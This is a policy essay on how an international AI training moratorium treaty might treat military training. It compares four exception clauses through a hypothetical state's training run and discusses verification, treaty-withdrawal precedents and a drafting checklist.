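It also relies on technology that is not ready. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips, and that secure on-chip mechanisms will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, paragraph 3 of the same article may matter more. If the technical body can't get enough assurance that a site's chips are not doing forbidden work, the owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Anyone who copies paragraph 5 should copy paragraph 3 too, because otherwise inspections could gradually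 be weakened until they stop altogether.

One automated check would suit a sensitive site that only runs existing models. Scher (2025) explains in a recorded talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors could limit the speed of the links between groups of, say, 64 chips. Groups running a finished model hardly need to communicate, but groups training one together normally exchange updates after every step.

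Suppose the site tried to train a model with 100 billion parameters over links of 25 gigabits a second. (The earlier draft treats chips with faster links than that as one cluster.) At 16-bit precision, the updates would total about 1,600 gigabits, so each exchange would take 64 seconds. The exchanges alone would take more than a year for half a million training steps. But developers already have methods that exchange updates far less often, and Scher leaves open whether the limit would still work if those methods improved.

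### What other drafts say about military training

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is the most explicit draft. It would require each state to prohibit both civilian and military development of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. But it offers few ways to verify that militaries comply. States would report their own large stocks of chips, promise to negotiate later about outside inspectors, and settle disputes through talks.

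Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which public bodies would audit large models and governments would have to pause the dangerous ones. They write that it would "ideally" cover models for civilian or military use, which suggests they expect to bargain over the point. They also reject an exemption, found in several other proposals, that would let an international laboratory train above the limit. A government refused a military exception could reasonably ask why such a laboratory should get one.

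Of the proposals they review, the closest to clause A is a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify each state's AI rules. The plan covers the governance of civilian AI.

The proposal from the campaign group PauseAI (2024) does not mention armies or classified work. It would bar general models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or expected to be more capable than GPT-4, unless their developers could guarantee safety. An international agency would have to approve smaller runs above a certain size. The training ban in the MIRI draft does not mention armies either, but each state promises not to conduct forbidden training or permit it within its jurisdiction, which clearly covers military laboratories.

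A government might still argue later that a treaty about commercial AI was never meant for its army, particularly since many other AI texts leave armies out. Adding the words "civilian or military" to the ban would remove that argument.

### One run under four clauses

Suppose Norland's intelligence agency wants a model that finds and repairs flaws in the software of banks and power grids. It plans to use 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents at one of its own sites. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 15 days and pass the MIRI draft's limit on the third day.

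Under clause A, Norland can start whenever it likes. Its rival learns nothing through the treaty, although the rival's satellites may notice the site. If the rival asks about the site, Norland can truthfully reply that the treaty does not apply there. Norland could also run the chips for 90 days instead of 15, and so do six times as much training, without breaking any promise.

Clause A would also damage the rest of the treaty, because Norland would not have to register the chips. Inspectors who followed chips from the factory to the data centre would be unable to find 10,000 of them, and Norland could explain that gap, or a much larger one, by saying the army had the missing chips. A drafter who has to accept clause A should at least keep military chips in the register.

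Clause B gives the rival a week's warning but perhaps no other information, since a notice could be one sentence long. The run would start on day 7 and finish on day 22. Nobody could lawfully stop it, because only Norland judges what is necessary. A rival with chips ready could send its own notice on the day it received Norland's, and both would have new models at about the same time.

If Norland announced 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then did six times as much, the rival might see the site still drawing power after day 22, but that would prove little unless Norland had given an end date. Clause B would be much better if it required each notice to state the site, chips, FLOP and dates, because other states could then catch some false notices.

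Under clause C, a few cleared officials in other countries learn on day 0 where the run will take place, how large it will be and what it is for. Inspectors count the chips during the next two weeks. The run starts on day 14 and ends around day 29, unless the technical body stops it beforehand. The body can do so only if the run fails the conditions in paragraphs 1 and 2. Doubt that Norland's banks are in danger is not a permitted reason.

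Silence from the technical body counts as consent, so a hostile official cannot block a run by ignoring the form. The draft from If Anyone Builds It has a similar 30-day rule for runs within its limits, but it lets the agency extend the period as often as it likes, which could amount to a veto. Clause C allows no extensions, though the review period pauses while Norland keeps inspectors out.

Norland would probably fail if it lied about the number of chips, but it would have a better chance if it lied about the amount of training. At full utilisation and 8-bit precision, 10,000 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 15 days, which is five times the cap. To enforce the cap, inspectors would need reruns and sensors that are still at the pilot stage. They would also find it hard to disprove a false claim about the training's purpose.

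Lowering the cap on chips would reduce what Norland could gain by expelling the inspectors. At ordinary utilisation, 10,000 chips could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the following 90 days, while 2,000 chips could add only 6 × 10^24. But with 2,000 chips the honest run would take 73 days, and a state expecting an attack might not want to wait that long.

Clause D forbids the run. Norland would have to use its existing models or train a smaller one with 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the compute it planned to use. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run of that size would match the planned one after about 18 months, but the MIRI draft also restricts the research that would produce those gains. If Norland trained in secret at the site, the sensors would have to trigger an alarm and someone would have to act within three days.

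| Clause | What the rival learns, and when | Who can stop the run | What happens if Norland lies | What Norland loses by complying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing through the treaty | Only Norland | It can call almost any run military | Nothing, but its rival is equally free |
| B | That a run is coming, 7 days before | Only Norland | The rival may suspect a larger run but can't prove it | Surprise and a week's delay |
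| C | Site, chips, size, dates and purpose, 14 days before | The technical body beforehand, and inspectors if the facts change | False chip counts probably come out, false sizes might, and false purposes probably do not | Two weeks, some secrecy and its allowance for two years |
| D | The number of chips from the register, and continuous readings from the site | The run is illegal from the start | Sensors have about three days to catch it before it passes the limit | The model, or most of its training |

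Clause D looks best for the rival, but only if the sensors work. If they don't, the rival might prefer clause C, because Norland would have to let inspectors into the site to get its model, whereas under clause D it could keep them mostly outside. But clause C would leave Norland with a new model, and other states would want one as well. If ten states used their full allowance, they would average five runs a year above the moratorium's limit.

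### Whether a state without an exception would leave

A defence ministry will probably argue that a state denied an exception will leave the treaty and then train as much as it likes. Nearly all arms treaties allow withdrawal, and the best-known example is Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and describe those events. The state judges for itself whether the events justify withdrawal, but it must announce its decision and remains bound until the notice period ends.

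Only North Korea has used Article X. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the inspectors' demand to see two undeclared sites. It suspended the notice that June, after talks with the United States and one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, having expelled the inspectors, it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Many other parties do not recognise this withdrawal (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

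North Korea faced few consequences at first for leaving the treaty. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the first nuclear test. But the withdrawal gave other governments more than three years of public warning that a test might come. Under an exception like clause A, North Korea could have kept its plutonium away from inspectors while remaining a member in good standing.

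The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had a similar clause, with even fewer consequences. It gave six months' notice in December 2001, and nobody imposed sanctions. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force. A threat by the United States or China to leave a moratorium would therefore be fairly believable.

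Withdrawal would be a slow way to get Norland's model, however. Even the NPT's three-month notice period is six times as long as the training run. Miotti and Wasil's draft requires six months and the MIRI draft 12. Finke recommends four, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that had started to build one. A government that expected a cyberattack next month would gain little from withdrawing under any of these terms. Without an exception, it might well train in secret and withdraw only if someone caught it.

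Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdrew lawfully would also have nothing to train on, because it would have lost its large clusters. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers, though their draft does not include them:

- switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters
- chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences
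- data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew

All of these would make leaving harder, but an intelligence agency would hate to depend on them.

Drafters could also omit the withdrawal clause. Finke would do so if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But a state can plead a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members might qualify. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons allows withdrawal with 12 months' notice, but a state that is at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the war ends. In a moratorium, that rule would bind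 a government just when it most wanted to train, so the government might ignore the rule.

An exception can keep some states in the treaty, but it also encourages others to train when they would otherwise have complied. Suppose ten states value a new military model at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each would lose 8 by leaving the treaty. With no exception, two states leave and eight comply. Now add an exception that requires a state to give up time, secrecy and some of its rivals' trust. A state will use it if it values the model more than what it gives up.

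| Clause | Cost of using it | States that train | Departures it prevents | States that would otherwise have complied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | No exception | 2, after leaving | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a quiet exception is a poor answer to the threat of withdrawal. All three exceptions keep the same two states in the treaty, but those that are easier to invoke are used by more states that would have stayed anyway. Clause C may be worth the two extra training runs it allows, since a state that leaves escapes both the cap and the inspectors.

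This changes if the penalty for leaving is only 2. Eight states would then leave if they had no exception, and clause C would not keep any of them, because leaving would hurt them less than using the clause. So a tight exception needs a withdrawal clause with a heavy penalty. A treaty probably could not impose one on the United States or China, although each might still worry that leaving would free the other to train.

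Some states might also refuse to join. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that rival states are unlikely to commit to a new institution if they have to share data and might lose a competitive advantage. This counts against clauses C and D, which both bring outside checks into an intelligence site. Governments would more readily sign a treaty with clause A, but that treaty would restrain only their civilian laboratories.

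It might help the United States and China to practise the declarations in clause C before either has to give up any training. In MIRI's sketch of a path to a treaty, the two countries would notify each other of major training runs before negotiating any limits, and they could use those notices to try out the declarations.

### A drafter's checklist

| Choice | Error it guards against |
| --- | --- |
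| Apply the ban to "civilian or military" training | A government later claims that the treaty never covered its army |
| Keep military chips in the register even if military runs are exempt | Any missing chip becomes a military secret |
| List the permitted purposes and close the list | A ministry describes any large run as defence |
| Count all the training behind a model, including that of earlier models | A state adds several allowances together |
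| Limit chips and days as well as FLOP | A site could do far more training than the state declared |
| Decide how the FLOP cap will change as algorithms improve | The same allowance buys a much stronger model each year |
| Require notice before the run, and say what it must contain | A state sends one sentence, or reports the run after it has finished |
| Set a deadline for review, and stop the clock if the state refuses access | A rival blocks a run by delay, or the state waits until time runs out |
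| Take away the interested state's veto | A government protects its own run from review |
| Deny the exception to any run that others discover before its declaration | A state calls a hidden site military once someone has found it |
| Say who may designate a sensitive site, and cap the chips at such sites | Every data centre becomes sensitive |
| Require owners to switch off chips that nobody can check | Gentler inspection becomes no inspection |
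| Limit how often a state may use the exception | One emergency becomes a permanent programme |
| Make a state that withdraws describe the extraordinary events, which the MIRI draft does not require | A state leaves without giving any reason |
| Make the exception cheaper to use than withdrawal, but not by much | States leave because the exception is too strict, or use it because it is too easy |
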